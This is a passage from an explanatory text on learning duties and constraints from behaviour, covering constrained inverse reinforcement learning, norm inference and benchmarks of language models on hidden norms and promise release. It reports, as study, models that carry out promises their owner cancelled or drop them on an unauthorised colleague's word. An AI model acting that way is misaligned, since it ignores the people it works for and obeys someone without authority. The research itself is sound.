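For Samira, $c$ is 1 when she skips a signature and 0 otherwise, and the threshold $b$ is 0.1. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns each total into a weighted average over time, so $b$ limits the weighted share of parcels on which she skips a signature. Setting $b$ to 0 would forbid skipping altogether.

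An analyst who doesn't know about the agreement might try to explain the same record with a penalty for each skipped signature. Samira would skip every signature if the penalty were below 2 and none if it were above 2. At exactly 2, all rates of skipping are equally good for her, including the 10% in the record, so that penalty fits.

In December she has more parcels to deliver, and skipping a signature becomes worth 5. The constraint predicts that she will again skip 10% of signatures, while the penalty predicts that she will skip all of them, because she still gains 3 from each skip after subtracting the penalty of 2.

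The match between a constraint and a penalty is tighter for an agent who follows the Boltzmann rule. With $\beta$ set to 1 and a gain of 2, Samira would skip 88% of signatures if nothing stopped her. The constraint holds her to 10%, and so does a penalty of 4.2, which at this gain predicts 10% and no other rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove under mild conditions that such a penalty always exists for choosers of this kind. But the penalty that fits one setting need not fit another:

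| Gain from skipping | Skipped under the 10% constraint | Skipped under a penalty of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (she enjoys a chat at the door) | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 69% |

To hold her to 10% at a gain of 5, the penalty would have to rise to 7.2. A constraint therefore acts like a penalty that grows with the gain from the forbidden behaviour, and a researcher can tell it from a fixed penalty by varying that gain.

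This test doesn't separate duty from fear. If the employer dismissed anyone who skipped more than 10% of signatures, Samira's rate would be just as steady in December. Samira's behaviour in months when nobody checks would be better evidence, as with Marta's engines.

A constraint avoids one of the problems with Omar's assistant, which filled his evenings with lifts because every kept promise scored +3. Samira earns no reward for a signature, so an assistant that has learned her constraint has no reason to find her more parcels that need one.

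### What a binding constraint hides

Even an analyst who knows about the 10% limit can't infer much about what Samira wants. By the Boltzmann rule, she will skip exactly 10% of signatures as long as skipping is worth at least −2.2 to her. At −2, she would rather get the signature, and would skip only 12% if she were free to choose. At +20, she would much rather skip, but her record would be the same. An analyst who ignores the limit will estimate the value at −2.2 and conclude that she likes getting signatures.

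Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. Without constraints, a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour determines her reward up to a shaping term, as Cao and colleagues had shown. When a constraint binds, adding any positive multiple of its cost function to the reward also leaves her behaviour unchanged, so we cannot infer from her behaviour how strongly she desires what the constraint limits.

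That strength matters when the limit changes, for instance because the employer waives it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to new surroundings and limits only if it is correct up to a constant. The analyst can ensure this by considering only rewards that can't reproduce a shaping term or the constraint's cost function. That isn't possible in Samira's case, because a reward for skipping signatures has exactly the same form as the limit on skipping them.

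The researchers tested their theory in a simulated world of 36 cells. The expert could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two patches. Some learners accounted for these limits and others did not. Learners could place rewards either in every cell or only in the 20 cells around the edge. The table shows how far each learner fell short of the expert on the expert's own objective, before and after the researchers lifted the limits.

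| Learner | With the original limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, rewards at the edge | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Knows the limits, rewards anywhere | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards at the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row nearly matched the expert while the limits applied, because it could represent them as low rewards in the two patches. It did worst once the limits were removed. The test used a single small map, and the learners saw the expert's exact behaviour instead of a sample. But the learner failed in the same way as someone who mistakes Hanna's duty for a taste and then predicts what she will do after a release.

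### From avoided roads to forbidden ones

In that experiment, the learners that took account of the limits had been told what the limits were. Most researchers in inverse constraint learning instead assume that the reward is known and search for the constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of reward and constraints can fit the same behaviour, so researchers usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains whatever behaviour the reward does not.

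Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that if someone could have taken a higher-reward path and didn't, something on that path must be off limits. Their method samples higher-reward paths and looks for a set of forbidden places that would rule them out while leaving the observed paths open, though several sets may do this.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible constraints by how much more likely each makes the observed paths. Suppose Samira can reach the station in 10 minutes through the hospital grounds or in 12 along the river. If each minute lowers her reward by 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she will go through the grounds on 88% of mornings, but she takes the river route ten mornings in a row. Adding a constraint that forbids the grounds raises the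 probability of the river route from 12% to 100% each morning, which makes the ten observed trips over a billion times as likely.

Forbidding paths that had a share $p$ of the probability makes each remaining path $1/(1-p)$ times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any observed path. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds such constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most. They prove that the chosen constraints together remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

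The algorithm needs a stopping rule, because forbidding everything that nobody did would make the observed paths even more likely. It stops adding constraints when another one would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the observed behaviour. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, this rule made it miss a forbidden diagonal move that the agent would hardly ever have made even if it were allowed. The algorithm would have the same difficulty finding a duty that nobody is tempted to break.

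Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the reward beforehand from people crossing the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

Learning the reward from behaviour without the obstacle, and the constraint from behaviour with it, is a promising design for studying duty. Hanna's reward could be learned from the Sundays after her father releases her, and what the duty adds could be learned from her ordinary Sundays. But this algorithm couldn't learn her duty as a constraint against staying at home, because it requires every observed path to respect the constraint and she stays at home on 12% of ordinary Sundays.

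*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2021) made the approach more practical. It starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but represents the constraints with a neural network. The method can handle continuous quantities such as speed, and it doesn't need a model of the environment. The basic trade-off remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a balance between making the observed behaviour probable and keeping the set of constraints small, which the researcher sets by choosing a number.

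### Several errands, one constraint

Better data can reduce the reliance on that number. Samira's trips to the station never take her down Mill Lane, perhaps only because it leads somewhere else. If she drives down it on another errand, that shows it is open to her. If she avoids the hospital grounds on every errand, even when driving through them would save time, the case for a constraint there gets stronger.

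Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use this idea. Their example is a friend in your kitchen, who avoids breaking your plates whether you have asked for toast or for clean dishes. The method knows the reward for each task and assumes that all the tasks share a constraint. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
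2. Choose the constraint that penalises these policies most heavily compared with the experts' behaviour.

A policy that earns more than the expert by breaking plates will therefore lead the method to a constraint against breaking them.

Identifying the true constraint this way can take a very large amount of data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, provided that no policy is a mixture of the others and every policy reaches the limit the constraint sets. In Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid, with eight moves in each cell, that would mean 648 policies.

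Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint the wrong goal for realistic problems. They prove that, with enough rounds, their method finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe or safer. This guarantee suits a kitchen robot, but someone who wants to know what Samira thinks she owes the hospital still needs the constraint itself.

### Two kinds of expert on one map

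In May 2026, Shah and colleagues proposed a method that infers constraints and rewards together from people who want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* gives the example of drivers who share speed limits, though some want a quick route and others a scenic one. Like Tan and Ong's account of the cafeteria, the method assumes that people share constraints but have different preferences.

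The researcher decides in advance how many kinds of expert there are, say $K$. The probability of a path $\xi$ is then

$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of paths that come from experts of kind $k$, and $R_k(\xi)$ is the total reward such an expert gets from path $\xi$. $C$ is the set of forbidden places, and $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the path avoids them all and 0 otherwise. $Z_k(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R_k}$ over every permitted path, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Forbidding another place reduces $Z_k(C)$ and makes the remaining paths more likely.

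The paths don't come with labels to show which kind of expert made them. If they did, each kind's reward would be easier to estimate, and if the rewards were known, it would be easier to label the paths. The method therefore alternates between the two:

1. Calculate the probability that each kind of expert produced each path. If two equally common kinds would take a path with probabilities of 3% and 1%, the path has a 75% chance of coming from the first kind.
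2. Update each kind's share, and adjust its reward to fit the paths, giving more weight to those that it probably produced.
3. Among the places that nobody visited, forbid the one that raises the likelihood of all the paths most. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

It repeats these steps until the likelihood stops rising.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids of grass, rock, water and plain tiles. One kind of expert liked grass and the other liked rock, and neither could enter the water. They generated ten paths from each kind and mixed the 20 paths together without labels. The method learned which terrain each kind preferred and marked the water tiles as forbidden.

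On a five-by-five grid, its map of constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a 2021 version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method. If each tile counts as either forbidden or free, 0.027 amounts to less than one wrong tile out of 25, and 0.25 to about six.

The method also marked some dry tiles as forbidden because neither kind of expert had visited them. Its false-positive rate fell with more paths, and rose slightly when the grid grew but the number of paths stayed at 20.

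Modelling two kinds of expert doesn't explain why the method outperforms older methods. Shah and colleagues also ran a version that assumed all experts had the same preferences, using the same 50 randomly generated data sets. In the table, *precision* is the share of tiles marked as forbidden that really were, *recall* is the share of forbidden tiles that the method found, and F1 combines the two. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

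| | One kind of expert | Two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |
| Precision | 0.857 ± 0.176 | 0.869 ± 0.157 |
| Recall | 0.935 ± 0.141 | 0.955 ± 0.109 |
| F1 | 0.891 ± 0.155 | 0.907 ± 0.129 |

The difference of 0.016 in F1 is far smaller than the spread between data sets. The version with one kind of expert already has an error of 0.027, so the improvement over errors of 0.25 and 0.36 must come mostly from other differences between the methods. Shah and colleagues report that assuming two kinds of expert significantly improved how well the model explained the paths, but for the constraint scores they report only a trend in the same direction.

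The test also gives little evidence that the method can tell a constraint from a dislike. In the simulation, both kinds of expert disliked water and were also unable to enter it, so dislike alone could have kept them away. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will mistake a tile that the experts merely disliked for a wall. If the algorithm were applied to people, the same error would lead it to mistake a shared preference for a duty.

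### May not, cannot and would rather not

The water tiles in that test left the experts no choice, like the hose that watered both Paul's garden and Ines's. Finding them therefore doesn't show that a method can find a duty, which a person can break. Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat duties and physical limits alike. In their example, a driver has a legal limit of 100 km/h and an engine that can't accelerate faster than 4 m/s², and both count as constraints.

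Samira's ten mornings on the river road have at least three explanations. She may think she owes it to the patients to keep traffic out of the grounds, the gate may be locked, or she may like the view. If the learner assumes that she cares only about time, it will infer in all three cases that the grounds are forbidden. Yang and Sibai (2025) acknowledge this problem with their own method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. If an expert departs from the assumed way of doing the task for reasons unrelated to safety, the method will class the safe places the expert skipped as unsafe.

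A single drive through the grounds would at least show that the gate isn't locked, which would distinguish a duty to stay out from an inability to get in. But neither Scobee and Sastry's method nor Shah and colleagues' can use this evidence. Neither can forbid a place that somebody has visited, so after that drive both would stop considering the grounds as a possible constraint.

A constraint with a threshold above zero can accommodate lapses, but it treats them as permitted. Fitted to Ines's summer, it would allow her to miss 12% of dry evenings, though she may think she wronged Paul each time she missed one. Constraining an average also treats the people who are owed something as interchangeable. If Samira owes it to Mr Lund to get his signature before she leaves his parcel, collecting signatures from all his neighbours doesn't make up for skipping his.

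Many duties also give way to stronger reasons. With an injured child in the van, Samira would drive through the hospital grounds and think she was right to. An absolute constraint can't represent this, because it would hold in any emergency. The emergency would outweigh a finite penalty, but so would a large enough tip, just as a good enough football match would outweigh Omar's. The learner must infer which reasons override the duty, and neither a threshold nor a penalty specifies them.

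Purpose can matter in the same way. Suppose Samira avoids cutting through the grounds but drives in when she has a parcel for one of the wards. Kim and colleagues' method assumes one constraint for all her errands, so if the map records only places, the delivery would count as evidence that the grounds are open to everyone. The constraint would have to apply to driving through without business there, and the researcher would have to include in the model beforehand whether she has business there.

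Forbidding places is an especially poor way to represent duties to *do* something. Hanna can't fulfil her duty to visit her father just by avoiding certain places. We can express her duty as a prohibition by forbidding the state "Sunday is over and she hasn't visited", but the state must then record what she has done that day. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm could be extended to use such histories, and other methods handle deadlines and changing roles more directly.

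If the model doesn't represent waivers, these constraints will also persist after the person owed a duty has waived it. An assistant would then keep protecting Hanna's Sundays even after her father had released her from the obligation.

### Avoiding what can't be undone

A learned constraint may rule out more states than the duty behind it does, even with perfect data and a known reward. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that inverse constraint learning tends to recover every state from which the agent can no longer avoid a failure, not just the failure states. Control engineers call this larger set a *backward reachable tube*.

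Suppose Samira's only concern at a pedestrian crossing is not to hit anyone. Her loaded van needs 20 metres to stop from 36 km/h, so she never drives at that speed within 20 metres of someone on the crossing. A learner will therefore mark that whole stretch as forbidden at that speed. It can't tell from her driving alone whether she is avoiding only collisions or the whole stretch, because she would drive the same way in either case.

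Her own car can stop in 10 metres. An assistant that applies the van's constraint to the car will brake too early. Her duty hasn't changed, but the car gives her more ways to fulfil it.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle, using Kim and colleagues' method and about 200 pairs of starting points and goals for each car. The less agile car could change its speed and direction by less than half as much as the other. As the theory predicts, the method learned a larger forbidden region from this car. Both learned regions resembled the backward reachable tubes that the researchers had calculated directly. They conclude that a constraint learned from a less agile agent will make a more agile one too cautious. A constraint learned from an agent that can always swerve or stop in time is close to the true constraint and transfers better.

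People differ in self-control, just as they differ in the vehicles they use. In another invented example, a brother and sister have both promised their mother not to gamble. The brother knows he can't resist gambling once he is inside a casino, so he never goes in. The sister can walk past the tables, and she often has lunch in the casino's restaurant. A learner that has observed only the brother will infer that he must stay out of the building. If it applies the same constraint to his sister, it will wrongly rule out her lunches there.

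Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several agents with different abilities, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. For the brother and sister, the inferred constraint would then forbid the gambling tables but not the restaurant. We would still need to know that they had made the same promise, since the sister might be having lunch at the restaurant because she had promised less.

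## Learning the duties that come with a role

Many duties to act, such as a nurse's duty to answer a patient's bell, come with a role, so an observer can learn about one nurse's duties by watching other nurses. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner for such duties that assumes norms are shared.

### Apples and a dirty river

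In the simulation, agents move around a grid and gather apples. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and each action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Cleaners must clean the river, and farmers must give them apples in return. Each agent also has a marked territory, which only a rule protects from the others.

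Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their model a *norm-augmented Markov game*. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act in the same environment and each has its own reward function. The augmented version adds a cost for breaking rules. Suppose a history $h$ ends with agent $i$ taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. The agent's reward is then

$$R'_i(h) = R_i(s,a,s') - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu \mid h)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

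$R_i$ is the agent's own reward, which represents its desires. Each $\nu$ is a possible rule, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if the history breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't. $P_i(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability the agent gives to the rule being in force, and $C_i(\nu)$ is what breaking it would cost this agent. (The paper sums over sets of rules, which comes to the same thing.)

In the experiments, breaking a prohibition subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. An agent that is certain it may not take apples from someone else's territory therefore values a neighbour's apple at 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01, so it doesn't take it. The penalty is fixed, like the one fitted to Samira's missing signatures, so the agent would steal an apple worth 2. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe the penalty as intrinsic motivation, but an equally strong fear of punishment would produce the same choices.

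### A trigger, a goal and a deadline

A prohibition in this model names a type of action and a result that the action must not have, such as moving onto an apple in foreign territory. An obligation has three parts. For the cleaners they are:

- Trigger: the river is more than 30% dirty and the agent looks like a cleaner.
- Goal: the agent has cleaned the river.
- Deadline: 20 steps after the trigger.

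The agent breaks the rule if the trigger occurs and the goal isn't met in time. Once the cleaner has cleaned the river, she has no further duty to clean it until the next trigger. The rule includes no way for anyone to release her from the duty.

Planning with the full formula would be hard, so the agents use a shortcut. Normally they gather apples and respect the prohibitions. When an obligation is triggered, they switch to a second mode in which reaching the goal is worth 1 and apples are worth nothing. In this simulation, a large enough apple reward can therefore outweigh a prohibition but not an active obligation, because apples are worth nothing to an agent on its way to clean the river.

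### What a walk to the river reveals

The learner starts by giving each possible rule a probability of 5%. It updates that probability after every action it observes:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid h,s,\nu)$ is the probability that the observed agent would take action $a$ if $\nu$ were the only rule in force. The learner computes it by planning as if it were that agent and then applying the Boltzmann rule.

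Suppose, using invented numbers, that the river is 35% dirty and a cleaner has apples on one side of her and the river on the other. She would step towards the river 20% of the time without a duty to clean it and 60% of the time with one. Each step towards the river therefore triples the odds that the rule requiring her to clean exists. The rule's probability rises from 5% to 14% after one step, 59% after three and 97% after six. The learner accepts a rule when its probability reaches 95%, and then begins to follow it.

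Like most inverse constraint learning, this inference works only if the learner already knows the reward. In the simulation, the learner knows it because every agent values apples equally and the learner's model of the others includes this.

Even so, a cleaner might go to the river out of self-interest, because clean water means more apples later. The agents' discount factor of 0.9 makes that unlikely, since an apple 20 steps away is worth only about 12% as much to them as an apple now. If a learner assumed the same discount factor for people who plan further ahead, it could mistake their self-interested cleaning for duty.

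### Four real rules among thirteen

In the main experiment, an egalitarian learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The researchers ran it 13 times. There were 68 candidate rules, of which the experienced agents followed five (two prohibitions and three obligations). These are the average results:

| Steps watched | Share of the five real rules found | Share of accepted rules that were real |
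|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The learner found about four of the five rules (83%) in 300 steps, which is fast, as methods that learn norms by trial and error can need millions. But if those four were 32% of the rules it accepted, it accepted about 13 in total, and about nine were false. Watching for longer added false rules faster than real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, the learner still accepted about nine false ones.

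Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the false rules to two main causes. The first is that agents can comply with a prohibition by accident. The learner often inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. The second is that many candidate rules overlap. They include separate duties to clean at 30% dirt, 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%, and a cleaner who obeys the first obeys all the others. A learner that weighed the candidates against each other could attribute the cleaning to one of them, but this one updates each rule separately, so the same walk to the river raises the probability of all seven. Some of these errors are harmless, because anyone who cleans at 30% has nothing more to do at 35%. But the ban on moving would stop an agent when the river most needed cleaning.

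The learner also missed a real duty. After 300 steps, it gave the farmer's duty to pay an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the grid to hand over the apples, and the learner often took missing payments as evidence that the duty didn't exist. A visitor who saw bells go unanswered on an understaffed ward might similarly decide that nurses needn't answer them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would distinguish a duty that people fail to fulfil from one that doesn't exist. Their learner had little evidence for making this distinction, because nobody in the simulation apologised for a late payment or complained about one.

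Duties attached to a role were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, six learners shared the grid, two in each role, and novices replaced them as they "died". A prohibition on eating apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, while the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A novice could learn the prohibition from all five of the others, but a novice cleaner could learn her duty from only one other cleaner. Every ten steps, the agents also redrew the set of rules they would follow, so a cleaner could abandon her duty halfway to the river.

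A further experiment began with three learners and no rules in force. Each learner tried out possible rules and assumed that the others already knew the real ones, so it took their trials as evidence. The three came to agree on a set of norms, many of them useless, such as a rule against moving while facing east. The assumption is reasonable for a new nurse on a ward full of experienced ones, but in this experiment all three learners were new.

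### Duties that depend on the past

Ordinary IRL can't represent the cleaner's deadline if the state records only where the agents and apples are and how dirty the river is. The same state can occur five steps after the trigger, when the cleaner has plenty of time, or 20 steps after it, when she is late. A reward function on states and actions has to give the same action the same reward in both cases, so it can't penalise her only for being late. Adding a countdown to the state solves the problem by restoring the *Markov property*, the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the state contains everything relevant about the past.

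Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that IRL by itself can't represent some agents that follow norms. Their example is a robot that looks after a patient. On each step there is a 10% chance that the patient asks for care and a 10% chance that he asks the robot to stop. The robot should give care only if his latest request was for care. The researchers generated correct demonstrations, used IRL to infer a reward from them, and tested the resulting behaviour. In each of 500 trials, the IRL robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

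The general argument is right, but this example doesn't support it well. The state also recorded whether the robot had given care on the previous step, and a robot that has behaved correctly so far needs no other memory. It can obey any request and otherwise repeat its last action. The IRL method failed because its reward could depend only on the state. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, and this effect is the same from every state, so under any such reward the same action is best everywhere. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time. A reward that also depended on the action would have worked. The robot would need more memory if it also had to leave the room to answer the door, because its last action would no longer show what the patient had asked for.

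Defenders of IRL can reply that the designer should just add the latest request to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues consider three ways of doing this:

- The designer includes whatever history the norm depends on. They object that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm.
- The designer includes the whole history. The agent is then never in the same state twice, and can't learn from experience.
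- The learner works out what to remember as it goes. They accept this, but say that it is what their own method, *norm inference*, already does.

Norm inference searches for a short logical statement, with terms such as "always" and "until", that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. It then builds a memory that stores only the information needed to check that statement. Kasenberg and colleagues expected that this method could in principle find the care rule, but slowly, and they did not report testing it on that task.

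Their first objection seems too strong when applied to promises. A designer who has never heard of Omar or Lise still knows that promises, deadlines and releases matter, and can have the state record all three for everybody without knowing what each person owes.

A method that can represent a duty may still be unable to detect one. Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to simulated agents that followed no norms and only maximised randomly chosen rewards. Following the inferred "norms" often earned nearly as much reward as the agents' original behaviour. They present this as a strength, because the method can imitate either kind of agent, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence of a duty, as with Hanna's visits.

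### Obligatory, or just the quickest way

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use a much simpler rule to infer obligations from demonstrations. If all the demonstrators who reach a state take the same action there, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each one as permitted. It treats any action that nobody took as forbidden.

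The test took place in a simulated supermarket, where the first task was to walk to the shopping baskets. The learner used 1,000 demonstrations to mark exactly one action as obligatory in 278 of the 349 squares where it had to decide what to do. That left it few choices to learn, and it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do as well.

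The method is a good way to learn a task without breaking rules, but most of those 278 "obligations" are probably just steps along an efficient route. The demonstrator was a program that lost 1 point for each step and 50 for each norm it broke, so the scoring favoured the shortest permitted route. Applied to Hanna, the method would label every turn on the way to her father's house a duty. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action labelled obligatory may only be the best one available.

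A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compares complete shopping trips, finds the places they have in common, and notes what changed from each of these places to the next. From two trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Of these, the shopper owes the shop only payment. More varied trips would help a little, since someone buying a single carton of milk will skip the basket but still pay. But leaving would stay on the list however many trips were added, because every shopper leaves eventually.

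### Asking a language model

All of these methods can learn only rules that a researcher has made it possible to express. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could propose likely rules for a learner to test.

Language models can list the duties of common roles. For *RoleConflictBench*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write three expectations for each of 65 roles, then checked them by hand. One expectation of a grandparent, for example, was to keep in regular contact with the family. The researchers turned these expectations into 13,914 stories in which two duties clash, with different degrees of urgency, and asked ten models which role should come first.

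They report that the models mostly followed fixed preferences between roles and did worse than random choice at responding to urgency. The second claim depends on their scoring, in which 0 is perfect and a coin toss gets 50. The models scored between 72 and 86. The score squares the errors for each pair of roles, which penalises firm preferences. A model that firmly chose the more urgent role in three-quarters of pairs, and always favoured the same role when the two were equally urgent, would score 75. The models may therefore have chosen the more urgent role more often than a coin toss would, though they were far from following urgency consistently.

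Recognising an unfamiliar duty from behaviour is harder. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated settings such as a café, each with an arbitrary hidden rule. A red X, visible to everyone, appeared on anyone who broke the rule. A model had 200 steps to work out the rule, and then had to complete errands without breaking it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, fully succeeding in 55.3% of test runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when given the rule, so most of its failures came from not having found the rule.

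The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the rule themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing in a false rule while other agents made 173 moves that broke it without penalty. The apple-gathering learner, by contrast, never sees a punishment and learns everything from what others do.

Language models can also accept too many rules. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer had to pick up a group's hidden writing rule before the other members would share their answers. Some members also had habits that nobody enforced. When models described the rule in words, they often included these habits. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the description also required a second symbol and two made-up or irrelevant words. Since the habits belonged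 to individual members, comparing members should have shown that the habits weren't part of the group's rule.

Li and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5.6 Sol, though they tested it only on eight rules it had already mastered. When they gave all the other agents an unenforced habit, the model never mistook the habit for the rule, but it made more mistakes under two of the eight rules.

### From a role to a single creditor

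Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can find only duties shared by everyone with the same appearance. Its list of rules includes "if you look like a farmer and haven't paid anyone for 20 steps, pay someone", but no rule that mentions the cleaner who did the work. If she told the farmer to keep his apples, he would stop paying, and the learner would count this as evidence that farmers have no duty to pay. The learner also assumes that the agents it watches are certain of the rules, so it would also be misled by a farmer who didn't pay because he had never heard of the duty.

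A more general rule could cover duties like Omar's: "If you have promised someone that you will do something by a certain time, and they haven't released you, do it by then." This rule has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. Given a record of promises and releases, a learner could pool evidence about the rule from everyone who makes promises.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can keep track of who may release them from their promises. In scripted group chats, an assistant promises one person to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Later, somebody cancels the request. Only the person who asked, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can release the assistant, so a manager has no such power by default.

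Six models made two opposite errors, keeping promises that had been cancelled and dropping promises that still held. After the person owed the promise cancelled it, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but when a colleague who was not owed the promise told it to drop the promise, it did so in 89% of runs. Some of these lapses were forgetting, because it also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

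Wei and colleagues then gave four of the models the missing information piece by piece. Stating the principle, or recording whom the promise was owed to, led the models to drop fewer promises on the wrong person's word. Only recording whether the promise was still owed stopped them from carrying out promises that the right person had cancelled.

An assistant can keep this record itself. When five models kept a ledger of their commitments, four stopped carrying out cancelled promises. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was 49% accurate when given only a paragraph explaining who may release whom from a promise, and 83% accurate when it also kept the ledger.

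The assistants in these chats could see their own promises, but a learner watching Omar would have to find his promises in his messages and conversations, many of which it would never see. A record of his promises and Lise's releases would show which of his evenings came after a release, which are the evenings required for the waiver test.
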